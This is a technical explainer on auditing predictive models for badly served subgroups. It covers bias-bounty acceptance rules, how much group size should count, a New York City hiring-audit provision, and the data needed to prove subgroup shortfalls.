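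In the remaining scenario, the forest pockets did worse than a method that learned from the differences in the model's errors, scoring 0.23 against 0.38. Risk was high at both ends of a feature's range, but the planted error affected only one end. The forest put people from both ends in the same pockets because their risks were similar.

In another 15 scenarios, the error affected everyone whose features fell within some range. When the errors were small, the combined audit beat every available alternative in 12 of the 15. The table shows five of these results, including all three losses.

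| Where the error was | Combined audit | Groups learned from the model's errors | Best other grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a useful predictor, linear risk | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| In opposite directions that cancel overall, nonlinear risk | 0.45 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| On a feature unrelated to a numerical outcome | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| On a feature unrelated to a rare yes-or-no outcome | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
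| At one end of a feature with high risk at both ends | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.28 |

The losses on unrelated features occur because a forest that ignores a feature scatters the affected people over many pockets. When the planted errors were twice as large, the combined audit won only 8 of the 15 scenarios and lost 6. Large errors are easier to learn directly, so the advantage of outcome-based pockets depends on how large the model's errors are.

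The headline figures have other caveats. Modenesi and colleagues decided to combine the two sets of pockets after seeing how each performed alone, although new simulations with numerical outcomes confirmed the pattern. They compared ways of forming groups within their own audit, not complete competing programs. The false alarm rate was mostly near or below 5 per cent, but it rose to 9.1 per cent in tests of average error where people in the same unit had related outcomes.

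#### Patients, hospitals and X-rays

Modenesi and colleagues then audited a commercial score that health systems used to choose patients for extra care, which earlier research had shown to understate Black patients' needs. They used 48,784 synthetic records from that research, each covering one patient for one year, and converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The predictions looked almost perfect on average, at 1.35 conditions compared with an actual 1.36.

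In one pocket, however, which held a third of the records, mostly patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, the predictions were on average 0.78 conditions too low. In the four healthier pockets, they were between 0.19 and 0.72 too high. The second set of pockets isolated the sickest 3 per cent, for whom the score predicted an average of 4.3 conditions and the true average was 7.7. Each of these pockets, together with a shift in its predictions, is a certificate of suboptimality. Adding 0.78 to every prediction in the high blood pressure pocket, for example, would reduce the squared error there by about 0.6.

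The score underestimated the number of conditions Black patients had by 0.65 more than it did for white patients. The pockets show two reasons for this gap. First, 49 per cent of Black patients' records were in the high blood pressure pocket, where the score was too low for both races, compared with 33 per cent of white patients' records. Second, within that pocket, the score was 0.61 conditions further below the truth for Black patients than for white patients. Raising every score in the pocket by the same amount would address the first problem but not the second.

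A new model trained to predict illness directly showed no detectable racial gap within any pocket, though a small overall gap of 0.13 remained. The released records are synthetic, so these figures may not hold for the original patients.

The same method gave less definite results for APACHE IVa, a score that predicts deaths among intensive-care patients. In a low-risk pocket containing half the patients, it predicted 5.4 per cent mortality, but 2.4 per cent died. It also predicted too many deaths in a pocket of mostly ventilated patients, but that finding would not pass the stricter test that, based on the simulations, seems appropriate for data grouped by hospital. Two chest X-ray classifiers, also accurate overall, underestimated the chance of fluid around the lung by 23 to 28 percentage points in a pocket containing 3 per cent of images.

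Small groups remained a problem in the intensive-care data. Only two pockets had enough patients to compare Black and white patients, and neither showed a detectable gap. The audit could not compare Hispanic and white patients at all, because the Hispanic patients were concentrated in the equivalent of about four hospitals.

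## How much a group's size should count

An auditor who has found a group and a better model for it still has to show that the finding is large enough for the developer to act on. Otherwise the developer would have to rebuild the model for a gain of a few dollars, or for a handful of people who happen to be in the data. Most rules depend on both the group's gain and its size, but they differ widely in how much size counts.

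### The acceptance rule

In the income competition, Globus-Harris and colleagues accepted a pair (g, h) if

w · (L(f, g) − L(h, g)) > α.

The expression in brackets is the improvement Δ, so the rule compares the weighted improvement w·Δ with a threshold α that the organisers chose in advance.

This product is exactly the amount by which the overall error falls when h takes over on the group. Let f′ be the combined model, which uses h for members and f for everyone else. Splitting the overall error between members and non-members gives

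L(f) = w · L(f, g) + (1 − w) · (error of f on non-members),

L(f′) = w · L(h, g) + (1 − w) · (error of f on non-members).

The final terms are identical. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves L(f) − L(f′) = w·Δ.

Suppose the income model in the running example has an overall mean squared error of 0.03, which corresponds to a typical error of about $17,300. Using the better alternative on group A lowers the overall error by the group's weighted improvement, 0.0009, and the typical error falls to about $17,060. Using the better alternative on group B instead lowers the overall error by 0.0006, and the typical error falls to about $17,150. The calculation has to use mean squared errors because typical errors do not average in this way.

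### A limit on the number of accepted findings

Each accepted finding lowers the overall error by more than α, and the error cannot fall below zero. If the first model f₀ has an error of L(f₀), the number of accepted findings T must therefore satisfy

T < L(f₀) / α.

If the starting error is 0.03 and the threshold is 0.001, the developer will accept fewer than 30 findings, no matter how many people take part or how complicated their models are. If no model could bring the overall error below 0.02, at most 0.01 can be removed, and the developer will accept fewer than 10.

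The bias bounty paper gives the limit as the starting error divided by the threshold, and adds that this is at most 1/α. The competition paper gives only 1/α. That simpler figure assumes that losses lie between 0 and 1, so that the starting error is at most 1, and it does not hold for errors measured in dollars. The competition's final model had a typical error of $17,010, which is a mean squared error of about 289 million squared dollars. On that scale, a threshold of 0.001 becomes 10 million. Dividing 289 million by 10 million gives about 29, the same limit as on the scale from 0 to 1. Using 1/α instead would give a limit of one ten-millionth, which would not allow even one finding.

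The theorem in the competition paper also has a misprint. It defines Δ as the error of h minus the error of f, which is negative whenever h is better, so no real improvement could exceed α. The acceptance rule earlier in the same paper has the two errors in the right order.

### What a model can still get wrong

Suppose auditors have searched thoroughly and no pair exceeds the threshold. Then w·Δ is at most α for every group and every alternative model they could have submitted. Dividing by w gives

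L(f, g) ≤ L(h, g) + α/w.

The model may therefore still do worse than the best alternative by as much as α/w on any group. Globus-Harris and colleagues define an approximately optimal model by this inequality, with ε in place of α. They prove that the inequality holds exactly when no certificate has a weighted improvement above the threshold.

The table shows the permitted shortfall when α is 0.001. The figures in the last column apply if the best alternative has a squared error of 0.03 on the group, or a typical error of $17,300.

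| Group weight (w) | Members per 100,000 people | Permitted shortfall (α/w) | Typical error the audited model may have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50,000 | 0.002 | $17,900 |
| 0.02 | 2,000 | 0.05 | $28,300 |
| 0.002 | 200 | 0.5 | $72,800 |

Half the population gets nearly the best accuracy available, but the group of 200 gets almost no protection. A finding about this group can succeed only if the audited model's squared error on it is above 0.5, with incomes of zero to $100,000 scaled to run from 0 to 1. The model's predictions would have to be far worse than guessing $50,000 for everyone, which would give a squared error of at most 0.25.

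The rule therefore sets an implicit minimum group size, because the improvement cannot exceed the audited model's error on the group. If that error is 0.08, a finding can succeed only if the group's weight is more than 0.001/0.08 = 0.0125, even if the alternative is perfect.

### Groups A and B at a threshold of 0.0008

Now let the developer of the income model set α at 0.0008.

| Group | Weight (w) | Improvement (Δ) | Weighted improvement (w·Δ) | Accepted? |
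|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.003 | 0.0009 | Yes |
| B | 0.02 | 0.030 | 0.0006 | No |
| C | 0.05 | none | none | No |

The developer fixes the model for group A and leaves it unchanged for group B, though each member of B would gain ten times as much. For the same improvement to count, B would need a third more members, which would raise its weight to about 0.027. No threshold helps group C, because it has no better alternative.

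Real findings show the same trade-off between size and gain. Globus-Harris and colleagues list the improvements that one student team made to a yes-or-no prediction from census data in a 2022 class trial. The team's third improvement was for non-white people aged 17 to 24, who had a weight of 0.0526. It lowered their error rate by 0.0032, from 0.0447 to 0.0414 after rounding. The fourth was for people over 30 who worked without pay in a family business. They had a weight of only 0.0021, but their error rate fell by 0.0806, from 0.2258 to 0.1452.

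The weighted improvement is 0.00017 in both cases, so a rule based on w·Δ gives the two findings equal weight. Out of every 100,000 people, each change prevents about 17 mistakes, among 5,260 young people in one case and 210 unpaid family workers in the other. Someone who cares only about the number of mistakes would agree with weighting them equally, but the change prevents a mistake for about one in twelve unpaid family workers and about one in three hundred young people.

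### A minimum size with one standard above it

An auditor could instead ignore groups that make up less than some minimum share γ of the population and hold the model to one standard for all the others. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues take this approach to multicalibration. They tolerate the same amount of bias in every group above the cutoff, whether it makes up 2 per cent of the population or 60. Their upper bound on the size of the program that makes the predictions is proportional to 1/γ, so it rises as the cutoff is lowered to protect smaller groups.

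The same idea works for improvements. Suppose the minimum weight is 0.02 and the developer must act on any improvement larger than 0.01. Group B is just large enough, so the developer must act on its improvement of 0.030. Group A's improvement of 0.003 is too small to require action. The product rule gives the opposite result on the same evidence.

Globus-Harris and colleagues call a minimum size "slightly weaker" than their own rule because a low enough threshold on the product guarantees everything the minimum-size rule does. Let e be the largest shortfall the minimum-size rule permits, and set α = γ·e, which is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002 in this example. The permitted shortfall for a group with weight w is then γ·e/w, which is at most e when w is at least γ. Larger groups get a stricter standard, and groups below the minimum keep some protection.

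A fixed minimum also makes a sharp distinction between a group with a weight of 0.020 and one with 0.019, but auditors can avoid it if they may submit any group they like. For example, an auditor can take a group with a weight of 0.01 and an improvement of 0.04, then add other people with a total weight of 0.01 for whom the new model repeats the old predictions. The enlarged group has a weight of 0.02 and an average improvement of 0.02, which is above the standard of 0.01. In general, padding a small group of weight w up to the minimum γ changes its improvement from Δ to w·Δ/γ, which exceeds the standard e whenever w·Δ exceeds γ·e. For small groups, the minimum-size rule is then equivalent to the product rule. The minimum works as a separate size requirement only if the developer fixes the list of groups or refuses padded ones.

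### Allowances that depend on the number of members sampled

In multi-group learning, the allowance for each group usually depends on how many of its members are in the training data. A group that makes up a share w of the population has about n·w members in a sample of n people. Sun and colleagues want guarantees that adapt to this number, so they allow larger errors on smaller groups. In the general case, the allowance is proportional to 1/√(n·w), apart from logarithmic factors.

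An allowance based on the square root of group size treats small groups less harshly than the product rule's allowance, α/w. Group B has a fifteenth as many members as group A, so the product rule permits a shortfall for B that is fifteen times as large as A's. The square root permits one only √15, or about 3.9, times as large. B's members actually lose ten times as much as A's, so A has the stronger case under the product rule, but B has the stronger case under the square root.

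| How size counts | Measure for group A | Measure for group B | A group with weight 0.002 and the same improvement as B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product, w·Δ | 0.0009 | 0.0006 | Counts a tenth as much as B |
| Square root, √w·Δ | 0.0016 | 0.0042 | Counts about a third as much as B |
| Minimum weight of 0.02, then Δ | 0.003 | 0.030 | Does not count |

The numbers are comparable only within a row, because each rule would have its own threshold.

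Sun and colleagues also identify conditions under which the allowance shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/(n·w). One condition is that the best model for a group beats every different model in the class by a clear margin in each region where people belong to the same groups. The allowance then depends on w in the same way as α/w, but is much smaller for a well-sampled group. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a group with 10,000 members in the sample would have an allowance of 0.01 in the general case and 0.0001 in the faster case.

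These allowances describe how accurate a training method is guaranteed to be. They do not justify rejecting a complaint that an auditor has already proved. They also shrink as the developer collects more data, whereas α/w stays the same until somebody lowers α.

### New York City's 2 per cent option

The bias audits that New York City requires for hiring tools compare selection rates rather than errors, but small groups pose the same problem. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection lets an auditor leave a category out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The auditor must justify the omission, and the published summary must still give the number of applicants in the category and their selection or scoring rate.

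The department added this option to the final rule after receiving public comments. Its web page for the rule, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (DCWP, 2023), lists comments from two companies, Holistic AI and retrain.ai, that raised the issue of small samples. The rule took effect on 5 July 2023.

In the department's own example, the option would let an auditor leave out the group with the lowest impact ratio. The table of sex combined with race and ethnicity covers 2,571 applicants, so any category with fewer than 52 is below 2 per cent. Three of the fourteen categories are that small: Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander women (32 applicants), Native American or Alaska Native men (24) and Native American or Alaska Native women (17). The tool selected 7 of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives them an impact ratio of 0.789, the only one in the table below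 four-fifths. Without the three categories, the lowest ratio would be 0.806.

There is good reason to be careful with that figure, because the women's ratio would have been 0.90 if the tool had selected one more of the 17. But the summary still gives their selection rate, 41.2 per cent, so any reader can divide it by the highest rate, 52.2 per cent, and see how few people the result depends on. An acceptance rule that rejects small findings leaves no such record unless the developer chooses to publish them.

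However, a percentage is a poor measure of how much evidence there is. The department's second example has 168 applicants, and 2 per cent of them is 3.4 people, so an auditor has to calculate a ratio for a category with only four members. In an audit that pooled 4.2 million applications, the number in the hiring study by Bommasani and colleagues, the auditor could leave out a category with 80,000 applications, far more than a reliable selection rate requires.

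The product rule shares part of this weakness, because w is also the group's share of whatever population the developer chooses to audit. If group B makes up 2 per cent of workers across the southern states but 20 per cent in one county, an audit of that county alone would give a weighted improvement of 0.006 for the same gain per person, which is above the threshold of 0.0008.

### Whether the product values small minorities too little

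A subgroup audit is meant to find errors that a good average hides, but a rule based on w·Δ accepts a finding only if correcting it would improve that same average by more than α. One can fairly object that this brings back the problem the audit was supposed to solve. The rule also fits badly with Blum and Lykouris's argument from incentives. The representative of group B would decide whether to leave a shared system based on the 0.030 that each member would gain on average, regardless of the group's share of the population.

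One reply is that no rule can protect every group equally. Globus-Harris and colleagues point out that a finite sample gives less certainty about smaller groups, so any rule must be relaxed somewhat for them. Results from the income competition support this. On the data that decided acceptance, the error on each accepted group could not rise after the group was added to the model. On the final test data, this held for most groups but not fully for two, one with less than 1 per cent of the people and the other with less than 0.1 per cent. In the final test, 0.1 per cent was about 73 people.

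This argument justifies some allowance, but not one as large as α/w. Uncertainty about a group's average error is roughly proportional to 1/√w, as is the allowance of Sun and colleagues, and it shrinks as the sample grows. With enough data, an auditor could be almost certain that group B's improvement is close to 0.030, and the product rule would still reject it at a threshold of 0.0008. The rejection would then reflect the developer's decision that an improvement of this size for 2 per cent of people is not worth making, rather than a shortage of data.

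The developer can also lower α. Group B's finding succeeds at any threshold below 0.0006. To give a group with a weight of 0.002 the protection that a group ten times as large has at α = 0.001, the developer would have to lower α to 0.0001. With a starting error of 0.03, this would raise the limit on accepted findings from 30 to 300. A finding about the whole population would also succeed with an improvement of just over 0.0001, so lowering α makes the standard stricter for everyone without changing the balance between large and small groups.

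Lowering α can also cause overfitting, in which the model adapts to accidents of the data. Globus-Harris and colleagues saw this when they simulated their competition again with other thresholds, and they found that a higher α led to worse performance. They call the choice of α "tricky" and dependent on the data, and advise organisers to try several values with trusted users before a competition opens.

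The remaining reply is that small groups can combine. If two groups have no members in common, an auditor can submit them as one group, with each part keeping its own better model. The combined fall in overall error is the sum of the separate ones:

w·Δ = w₁·Δ₁ + w₂·Δ₂.

Suppose another group, which shares no members with B, has a weight of 0.01 and an improvement of 0.030. Its weighted improvement is 0.0003, and adding B's 0.0006 gives 0.0009, enough to pass a threshold of 0.0008. The auditor can also combine groups that overlap, but must count shared members only once and choose one model for them.

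If auditors can pool groups, a model that badly fails many small groups cannot pass a thorough audit. Suppose the model falls short by at least s on each of several separate groups with a total weight of W. Pooled together, these groups have a weighted improvement of at least W·s, so if no finding exceeds α, W can be at most α/s. With α at 0.001, at most 2 per cent of the population can be in separate groups on which the model falls short by 0.05 or more. This limit depends on auditors finding the groups and on the rules allowing them to submit such combinations.

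It does not protect any particular group. The 2 per cent could all be members of B, and their chance of redress then depends on whether somebody finds another badly served group to submit with them. It may also depend on the order of submissions. Suppose A and B have no members in common. If an auditor submits them together, the weighted improvement is 0.0015, and the developer fixes both. If the auditor submits A first, that finding is accepted, but the remaining improvement from B is too small to be accepted by itself. It is hard to see why B's claim should depend on how the findings are submitted.

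Pooling can also hide harm. The auditor could add a third group, with a weight of 0.01, on which the new model is worse by 0.02. The total falls only from 0.0015 to 0.0013, still well above the threshold. A developer can check for this by testing each group in a pooled finding separately, but those tests have the same small samples that were the reason for pooling.

The audit's purpose determines how convincing the replies are. If it is meant to remove as much avoidable error as possible across the whole population, w·Δ is the right measure, because it counts each person's gain equally. If each group has its own claim to the best accuracy attainable, w·Δ gives the wrong answer for B. Accepting every improvement the data could establish would follow that claim more closely, but would require many more corrections to the model.

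### Paying for findings

The best practical argument for using the product w·Δ is that it limits the total payout of a bias bounty, which pays outsiders for their findings. Globus-Harris and colleagues require that no sequence of submissions should guarantee anyone an unlimited amount. They propose paying for each finding in proportion to w·Δ, the amount by which it lowers the overall error. The total payout is then proportional to the total fall in error, which cannot be more than the starting error.

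Suppose the developer pays $10,000 for each 0.001 reduction in overall error. The finding for group A earns $9,000, and the one for group B would earn $6,000 if the threshold were low enough. With a starting error of 0.03, the developer can never owe more than $300,000, provided it corrects the model after every accepted finding. Otherwise, several people could claim payment for the same improvement.

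Paying by the product also removes any reward for splitting one finding into several. If the developer paid for the improvement Δ alone, an auditor could use some irrelevant feature to split group A into ten equal parts and collect ten times the money. When payment is by the product, each part has a tenth of the weight and earns a tenth of the amount, so the total stays the same.

The drawback is that almost all the money goes to improvements for large groups. The student team in the 2022 trial made fifteen improvements, which lowered the overall error rate from 0.2796 to 0.1668. The first two, one for men and one for women, produced 97 per cent of that fall and so would have earned 97 per cent of the payment. The last would have earned about 0.2 per cent, although it lowered the error rate from 0.56 to 0.32 for its group, which had a weight of 0.0009.

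The income competition awarded points in proportion to the fall in overall error, and the first seven accepted improvements to the shared model all came from one team. Globus-Harris and colleagues suggest that future organisers also increase the reward as more improvements are made or as time passes. That would give more reward for late findings, which in the 2022 trial mostly concerned small and specific groups. Organisers could still limit the total by capping the increase. With a cap of three times the basic rate, for example, the developer would pay at most $900,000 instead of $300,000. But participants who knew that rewards would rise might delay reporting errors they had found, and the model would keep making those errors in the meantime.

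## How much data it takes to prove that a group is badly served

The weighted improvement measures how much a correction would achieve. An auditor also has to show that the improvement exists in the population and is not an accident of the holdout sample. Groups A and B rank in the opposite order on that test.

### Measuring the two groups against chance

For each member of a group in the holdout data, the auditor subtracts the alternative model's squared error from the audited model's. The average of these differences is the estimate of Δ. If the differences have a standard deviation of s, and a sample of n people contains n·w members, then the standard error of the estimate, which is its typical distance from the true value, is

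s / √(n·w).

Suppose the holdout data cover 10,000 people, s is 0.1 in both groups, and the estimates match the running example.

| Group | Members in the sample | Estimated Δ | Standard error | Δ in standard errors | 95% interval for Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 0.003 | 0.0018 | 1.6 | −0.0006 to 0.0066 |
| B | 200 | 0.030 | 0.0071 | 4.2 | 0.016 to 0.044 |

Group A has the larger weighted improvement, 0.0009 against 0.0006 for B, but its interval includes zero. An alternative with no real benefit would match A's improvement by chance about once in 20 attempts, and B's about once in 90,000. The number of standard errors is Δ·√(n·w)/s, so groups rank by √w·Δ, not w·Δ. An auditor would need about 15,000 cases to reach two standard errors for A, and about 2,200 for B.

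Proving that an improvement exceeds a threshold is much harder than proving that it exceeds zero. If the threshold is 0.0008, A's weighted improvement exceeds the threshold by 0.0001. With 10,000 cases, the standard error of that improvement is about 0.00055. The auditor would need 1.2 million cases for the margin to equal two standard errors.

These figures assume that both models make predictions for the same people. *ProxyGuard* (Mahato and Dhungana, 2026), which tests whether a substitute dataset can stand in for the real one, pairs each person's two errors because this often removes variation that two separate samples would contain. If the two models' squared errors each had a standard deviation of 0.16, and the correlation between them was 0.8, their differences would have a standard deviation of about 0.1. If the models were tested on separate samples, each sample would need five times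 as many people to give the same precision.

### Why repeated checks mislead

If auditors submit 1,000 worthless alternatives, about 50 will look as good as A's, and the chance that any will look as good as B's is about 1 per cent. But an automated search can easily try a million, and about eleven of those would look as good as B's.

If the auditor lists all the findings before opening the holdout data, they can correct for testing many findings by dividing the permitted false alarm rate by the length of the list. At an overall rate of 5 per cent, B's finding would still meet the stricter threshold on a list of up to about 4,500 findings.

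This correction fails when auditors choose new submissions based on earlier results. Suppose few people share exactly the same features, and an auditor uses the features to assign everyone a random plus or minus. The auditor then submits a model that moves each prediction slightly up or down according to the sign. The signs contain no information about income, but by chance they will correlate slightly with the errors in the holdout data, positively or negatively, and the auditor can work out by how much from an exact score.

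After 1,000 such submissions, the auditor can combine them, reversing the unlucky ones and giving the most weight to those with the largest effects. If the audited model has a squared error of 0.03 and the holdout data cover 10,000 people, the combination will appear to lower the error by about

0.03 × 1,000 / 10,000 = 0.003.

That is more than three times the threshold of 0.0008. On new people, the same combination would raise the error by about 0.003.

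### A checker that reveals only accept or reject

In their bias bounty paper, Globus-Harris and colleagues limit what auditors can learn from the holdout data.

1. The developer sets the threshold α and the largest number of submissions, U.
2. For each submission, a program computes the weighted improvement w·Δ on the holdout data.
3. It accepts the submission if the result is at least three quarters of α. Otherwise it rejects it. The auditor learns only which of the two happened.
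4. The program stops after 2/α acceptances or U submissions.

If the holdout sample is large enough, every estimate is within α/4 of the true value, except with a small probability δ. Every rejected submission then has a true weighted improvement below α, and every accepted one has at least α/2. The program may accept or reject a submission whose true improvement is between α/2 and α. If α is 0.0008, the program must accept A's finding. B's true value of 0.0006 is exactly at the acceptance cutoff, which is three quarters of α, so whether the program accepts B's finding depends on chance.

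The required sample size comes from two steps. For a single finding fixed in advance, w·Δ is an average of n independent numbers between −1 and 1, and a standard inequality keeps it within α/4 of the truth if

n ≥ 32·ln(2/δ)/α².

The second step counts everything an auditor could possibly submit. A strategy for choosing submissions can use the holdout data only through the record of acceptances and rejections. With U submissions and at most 2/α acceptances, there are at most U^(2/α) possible records. For 10,000 submissions and a threshold of 0.05, that is 10^160, compared with about 10^3,010 if the program could accept any number. Each record leads to one next submission, so the developer can treat the whole contest as one very long list written in advance. Correcting for that list gives

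n ≥ 65·ln(2U/δ)/α³.

The table shows the requirement when α and δ are both 0.05.

| What the holdout data must check | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| One finding fixed in advance | 47,000 |
| 10,000 findings fixed in advance | 165,000 |
| 10,000 findings that may depend on earlier answers | 6.7 million |

Letting auditors react to earlier answers multiplies the amount of data required by about forty. Doubling the number of submissions to 20,000 adds only about 5 per cent, but halving the threshold multiplies the requirement by eight. Globus-Harris and colleagues mention that more complex methods, which add random noise to the answers, would reduce the requirement by a factor of √(1/α), or about 4.5 here.

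### What a practitioner can learn from a worst-case bound

A threshold of 0.05 is larger than the income model's entire squared error of 0.03, so no finding could meet it. At the running example's threshold of 0.0008, the formula requires 1.6 trillion cases, about 200 times the number of people alive.

The 2023 income competition used about 73,000 cases to decide which submissions to accept. For 10,000 submissions, the formula gives a guarantee only for thresholds above about 0.23. Even for one finding fixed in advance, the threshold would have to be at least 0.04. Yet the final model's squared error was only about 0.0004 higher on the final test data than on the data used to decide acceptance.

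The bound is so much larger than practice suggests because it allows for any population and any auditor, including one trying to exploit the holdout data. It also allows each person's contribution to vary over the full range from −1 to 1, although real differences in squared error are mostly much smaller. The next table shows how much this second allowance increases the number of members of group B that an auditor needs in order to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that an observed improvement of 0.030 is above zero.

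| Method | Members of B needed | Total cases in a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation with a standard deviation of 0.1 | 30 | 1,500 |
| Bound that uses the observed variance | 840 | 42,000 |
| Bound that uses only the range from −1 to 1 | 6,700 | 333,000 |

The middle row uses Mahato and Dhungana's default formula. It holds for any sample size, while the normal approximation can fail with 30 people if a few of them have very large errors.

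A practitioner can therefore rely on the bound when designing an audit. It supports hiding the scores, limiting the number of acceptances, and expecting smaller thresholds to require more data. But it is a poor guide to how many cases to collect, because a holdout set smaller than the bound requires may still be large enough. A developer can measure overfitting directly by keeping another sample unused until the end, as the competition's organisers did.

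### How the need for data grows

Checking a finding that a group is served worse than it could be is a different task from training a model with no such groups. The first methods for training such a model correct it one group at a time and need on the order of 1/α³ cases. The version in the bias bounty paper makes up to 2/α corrections and uses a fresh batch of about 1/α² cases for each.

Okoroafor showed in October 2026 that 1/α² training cases are enough in total. The method goes through the cases one at a time, and before each one, part of the program proposes pairs, each made up of a group and a model that would have beaten the predictions so far. The other part predicts by picking at random among the proposed pairs whose group includes the person. The final model averages the predictors from all the rounds. Each predictor is complete before its case arrives, so its error on that case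 is a fair estimate of its error in the population, and the method does not need a new batch for every correction.

The number of cases also depends on how flexible the groups and models are. The usual measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of people whom a class of rules can divide in every possible way. For linear threshold rules on eighteen attributes it is 19. With d_G for the groups and d_H for the models, the requirement is of order

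(d_G + d_H)/α².

Okoroafor also proves that no method can improve on this rate for yes-or-no outcomes, however much computing power it has. The proof uses a population in which every outcome is nearly a coin toss, and the learner must find out which way each coin is biased. It takes about 6,800 tosses to distinguish a coin that lands heads 51 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 49 per cent of the time with 95 per cent reliability, and halving the difference quadruples that number.

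The amount of data needed depends on how flexible the groups are as well as the models, because a rule such as "yes inside this group, no outside it" makes choosing a group a prediction problem too.

The matching bounds determine how the need for data grows, but not how much data a particular audit needs. The upper bound leaves out constants and logarithms. The constant in the lower bound is so small that the proven minimum is about three cases when groups and models are both linear threshold rules on eighteen attributes and the threshold is 0.001.

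#### When fewer cases are enough

Groups whose outcomes are nearly coin tosses require the most data, and many populations require less. Under the conditions that Sun and colleagues identify, ten times the data cuts a group's excess error to a tenth instead of a third.

For yes-or-no outcomes, it is enough that some model in the class makes the best possible decision for everyone in the group, and that nobody's probability of a yes is close to one half. Another model's expected error is then higher by at least a fixed amount for each person it decides differently. If its average error is only slightly higher, it must differ on very few people, so chance has little effect on the measured difference between the two models.

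Sun and colleagues also prove that the slower rate may be unavoidable if the best model has a clear advantage across the group as a whole but not in every region of shared memberships. Their method learns quickly on the groups that meet the condition and keeps the usual guarantee on the rest, without being told in advance which groups those are.

In the extreme case, some model makes no mistakes on the group. A model that is wrong about at least 1 per cent of the group has at most about a 5 per cent chance of being right about all 300 randomly chosen members, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. An auditor therefore needs on the order of 1/e members, rather than 1/e², to rule out error rates above e.

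*Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026) extends this faster rate to infinite collections of groups, provided that each group has a perfect model in the class. The method searches for a single rule that fits all the training data and, on each group, agrees with some model in the class. The paper also proves that this search can be computationally intractable. The result doesn't apply to the income model, because no model can predict the market traders' incomes perfectly.

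Even in this case, it matters whether the group is chosen after seeing the data. *A One-Inclusion Graph Approach to Multi-Group Learning* (Bergam, Deng and Hsu, 2026) obtains an expected error of order 1/n on any group chosen without looking at the sample. For a guarantee on the worst group in the sample, the paper proves that the rate can be no better than (log n)/n in general.

### What small groups cost

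The rates above concern the weighted shortfall, which is the group's weight times the average loss to each member. Suppose instead that the developer wants the average shortfall per member to be at most e in every group whose weight is at least γ. With Okoroafor's general method, the developer has to set α = γ·e, and 1/α² becomes

1/(γ²·e²).

Halving the smallest group weight then quadruples the data needed, which seems to be more than the problem requires. An auditor checking only one group would need about 1/e² of its members, and a random sample of 1/(γ·e²) people would contain that many.

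Okoroafor reaches this lower figure by training one model for each large group, then learning how to combine the models for people who belong to several groups. This works when each person belongs to a limited number of groups and a program can list them. The matching bounds concern only the weighted shortfall, so they don't settle whether the general problem can be solved with as little data.

The table compares the rates for a smallest weight of 0.02 and a permitted shortfall of 0.01. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the flexibility of the groups and models, so only the ratios between rows are meaningful.

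| Situation | Order of growth | Value |
|---|---|---|
| General method | 1/(γ²·e²) | 25,000,000 |
| Each person in a few listed groups | 1/(γ·e²) | 500,000 |
| A perfect model for every group | 1/(γ·e) | 5,000 |

### Why multicalibration takes more data

Multicalibration requires predictions to be unbiased within every group at each predicted value. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures failure by adding up the sizes of each group's weighted biases across all predicted values and taking the largest total. Keeping this total below α takes on the order of 1/α³ cases when the collection of groups can grow as α shrinks, compared with 1/α² for ordinary calibration, which has no groups.

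The proof uses a population with about 1/α types of people, whose average outcomes rise in small steps. Any model that is multicalibrated on a modest number of specially designed groups must estimate the average accurately for nearly every type. Each estimate takes about 1/α² cases, so the total is about 1/α³.

With a fixed number of groups, the rate returns to 1/α², because the group memberships divide the population into a fixed number of cells and the model can predict each cell's average. But twenty groups can produce more than a million cells, so this result soon stops being practical as groups are added.

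Anyone checking somebody else's model, such as a regulator, has to estimate its multicalibration error. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) shows that this takes a moderate amount of data but may take a very large amount of computation. For a model with 100 different predicted values, the paper's method needs 2¹⁰⁰ runs of a training program to give an accurate estimate. A rough estimate, which may be wrong by a factor of ten, takes fewer than 400 runs. For some classes of groups, training a new multicalibrated model is easier than measuring how far an existing one falls short.

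A certificate of suboptimality avoids this problem because anyone can check it by comparing two averages. A regulator can therefore verify a specific complaint far more easily than a claim that no valid complaint exists.

### Testing many groups at once

*Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) treats an audit as many statistical tests on one holdout set. It distinguishes certifying that a model performs adequately on a group from flagging groups on which it does not.

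To certify, the auditor needs error margins that hold for every group at once. Dividing the false alarm rate by the number of groups makes these margins wider than necessary when groups overlap, because their estimates then tend to be wrong together. Cherian and Candès instead use the bootstrap to estimate from the data how the errors are correlated.

1. Compute each group's disparity, meaning its average loss minus a target such as the overall average.
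2. Draw a new sample of the same size from the holdout data with replacement, so that some people appear several times and others not at all.
3. Recompute the disparities and record the largest change in any group, after scaling for group size.
4. Repeat many times, and base the margins on the change that only 5 per cent of the new samples exceed.

Margins are scaled to group size because results for a group of three people can vary wildly from one sample to the next and would otherwise determine the margin for every group. Above a minimum share of the data, 1 per cent in the paper's example, margins widen as groups get smaller, in proportion to 1/√(group size), as standard errors do. Below that share, they widen much faster. A group with a quarter of the minimum share gets a margin sixteen times as wide as a group at the minimum, whereas the square-root rule would only double it.

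In a demonstration with 4,000 artificial cases, a model gave ranges that should contain the true outcome 90 per cent of the time. The method checked 1,275 overlapping intervals of the single feature. It certified with 95 per cent confidence that the ranges contained the true outcome at least 80.2 per cent of the time in every interval of length 1, and at least 83.0 per cent in every interval of length 2. The confidence level is exact only in the limit of large samples.

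Cherian and Candès accept a weaker guarantee for flagging groups as badly served, because a false alarm does less harm than wrongly certifying a model as fair. They audited COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, on 6,781 people in 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. Their method flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, and limited the expected share of mistaken flags to 10 per cent.

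The same approach could test certificates by using the difference between two models' squared errors as the loss. The auditor may check every group in the collection, but must fix the collection and the alternative models beforehand. The approach therefore suits an internal audit better than a public contest, where participants react to each answer.

#### Who has to prove what

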